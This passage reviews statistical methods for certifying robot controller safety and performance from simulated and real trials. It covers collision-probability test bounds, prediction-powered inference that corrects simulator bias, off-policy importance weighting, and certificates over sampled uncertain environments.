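In the main test, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot drives past obstacles to a target in simulation. An earlier controller, designed without accounting for the simulator's randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting state. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same state. The test bound therefore puts the new controller's collision probability from that state in that simulator at no more than 0.46%, with 99% confidence (β = 1%).

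The paper's own guarantee of 95.95% is less convincing. It covers only the expected trajectory, so if half the runs hit a wall on the left and half hit one on the right, the average could still pass safely between them. The proof also uses a bound on the probability of an error at one state and command as if it held for all states and commands at once. If errors at 1,000 points were independent and each had a probability of 0.28%, one of the paper's values, the chance of at least one error would be 94%. Finally, the gap function allows a position error of about 0.112 per step, but the robot can move only 0.01 per step, so no controller could counteract errors of that size that always pointed towards an obstacle.

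**Testing components separately.** *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (2022) compares the simulation of each component with measurements of that component, then calculates an upper bound on the failure probability of the whole system. This is particularly useful when only one part of a working system, such as a sensor, changes. The paper states that its bounds are larger than safety applications typically require, and suggests using them as a check before expensive real-world tests.

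### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Engineers often want a confidence interval for a policy's average performance, not an upper bound on rare failures. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine n pairs of real and simulated trials with N additional simulated ones. In its simplest form, their estimate is

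average of the N simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) over the n pairs.

The second average, called the rectifier, corrects the simulator's bias. For example, if the simulator's average score is 80% in the additional trials and its scores in the pairs are 10 points too high on average, the estimate is 70%. This approach applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining a few reliable measurements with many easily produced predictions. If all scenarios come from the same distribution, the interval is valid at any sample size, however bad the simulator is, although a worse simulator makes the interval wider.

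Badithela and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that picks up objects and places them on a plate or in a box. They used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. Scores range from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. The table shows results for 60 pairs, with 90% confidence intervals. The first row is for a policy that had learned a single task, and the other two are for π0, a general-purpose robot policy that the researchers fine-tuned.

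| Test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the single-task policy, 700 additional simulations reduced the interval's average width from 0.187 to 0.16. With enough simulation, the remaining uncertainty comes from the rectifier, so the method can help only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. In the second test, about 500 additional simulations gave most of the benefit.

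In the third test, the policy's average real score was 0.983, which left almost no variation for the simulator to predict. Policies that need a 1% certificate have the same problem, so the method is much better suited to measuring moderate success rates than to certifying rare failures.

To increase the correlation, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for the policy in both runs of a pair. For each real run, they also averaged 20 simulated runs that started within a 2-centimetre square around the real starting position. These steps narrow the interval, but it is valid without them.

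The experiments don't fully meet the requirement that all samples come from a single distribution. The additional simulations used objects from a digital library rather than a random selection of the objects used in the pairs. In the second test, the average simulated score was 0.820 for the paired objects and 0.772 for the library objects. This gap of about five percentage points carries directly into the estimate. The gap may be due to chance, but the guarantee doesn't cover any difference between the two sets of objects.

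**Using real data from an older policy.** *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* uses the simulator only to train a new policy and bases the certificate entirely on real data from a safe policy already in operation. Both policies must choose actions at random with known probabilities. The method weights each recorded cost by the probability of the actions so far under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The weighted average estimates the new policy's expected cost before that policy runs on the real system. A bad simulator may produce policies that need more real data to be certified or are never certified, but it doesn't invalidate the certificate.

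The method needs a known limit on the weights. As in conformal policy control, each weight multiplies the probability ratios of all the steps, so weights can become very large in long runs. The method cuts off weights above the limit, which can make the new policy look safer than it is. The engineer must also train and choose the new policy without using the real data or test results from the current one. The certificate limits an expected total cost in which later costs count less, so it bounds the failure probability only if the engineer defines the cost that way.

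### Sampled environments known only from trajectories

An engineer may be able to make many runs in each of several environments without knowing any of them exactly. A drone, for example, can make many flights on a windy day, but nobody knows precisely how the wind affects each manoeuvre. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) derive a certificate for this case. They model each environment as a Markov decision process with finitely many states. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and these probabilities differ between environments.

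1. Train a policy on one set of sampled environments and keep N others for verification.
2. In each verification environment, count how often each action leads to each next state, and calculate an interval for every unknown transition probability. All the intervals in that environment hold together with probability at least 1 − γ.
3. Calculate the policy's lowest success probability under any transition probabilities within the intervals.
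4. Take the lowest result from the N environments as the guaranteed performance.

If all N lower bounds were correct, the test bound would limit the share of new environments in which the policy does worse. But with N = 300 and γ = 0.01%, the chance that at least one is wrong can be 3%, more than the total β of 1%. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow up to k of the lower bounds to be wrong and treat those environments as discarded scenarios. The share ε follows from

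P(more than k lower bounds are wrong) + Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i) = β,

with the sum running from i = 0 to k. For k = 1, the first term is 0.04%, which leaves 0.96% for the second and gives ε = 2.2%. The paper reports a slightly more cautious 2.7%. If the engineer knew all 300 environments exactly, ε would be 1.5%.

In the drone example, the policy must reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The certificate guarantees, with 99% confidence, a success probability of at least 71.0% in all but 2.7% of new environments. The lowest true success probability in the sampled environments was 71.1%, so the intervals lowered the guarantee by only 0.1 percentage points. In 1,000 fresh environments, the policy's success probability fell below 71.0% in only 0.3%. Discarding the ten worst sampled environments gives a higher guaranteed success probability but raises ε, the share of new environments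 where the guarantee may fail, from 2.7% to 7.5%.

All these tests took place in simulation, with up to a million trajectories per environment. On a real drone, where a new environment may mean a day with different weather, verification alone would take 300 days, with up to a million flights on each day.

An engineer who only wants to bound the overall failure rate can run the system once in each new environment. If the walking robot passes one run on each of 300 new terrains, its violation probability is at most 1.5% at β = 1%. But this test cannot distinguish a robot that fails in 1.5% of runs on every terrain from one that always fails on 1.5% of terrains. The difference matters to a customer who will use the robot at a single site.

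Measuring the robot's success rate on each terrain requires repeated runs. The theorem works with any lower bound that is correct with probability at least 1 − γ, so the engineer can count successful runs instead of estimating transition probabilities. If the robot succeeds from 1,000 independent starts on each of the 300 terrains, its success rate is at least 99.1% on all but 2.2% of new terrains. That takes 300,000 runs, which is feasible in a simulator but hardly feasible on a real robot.
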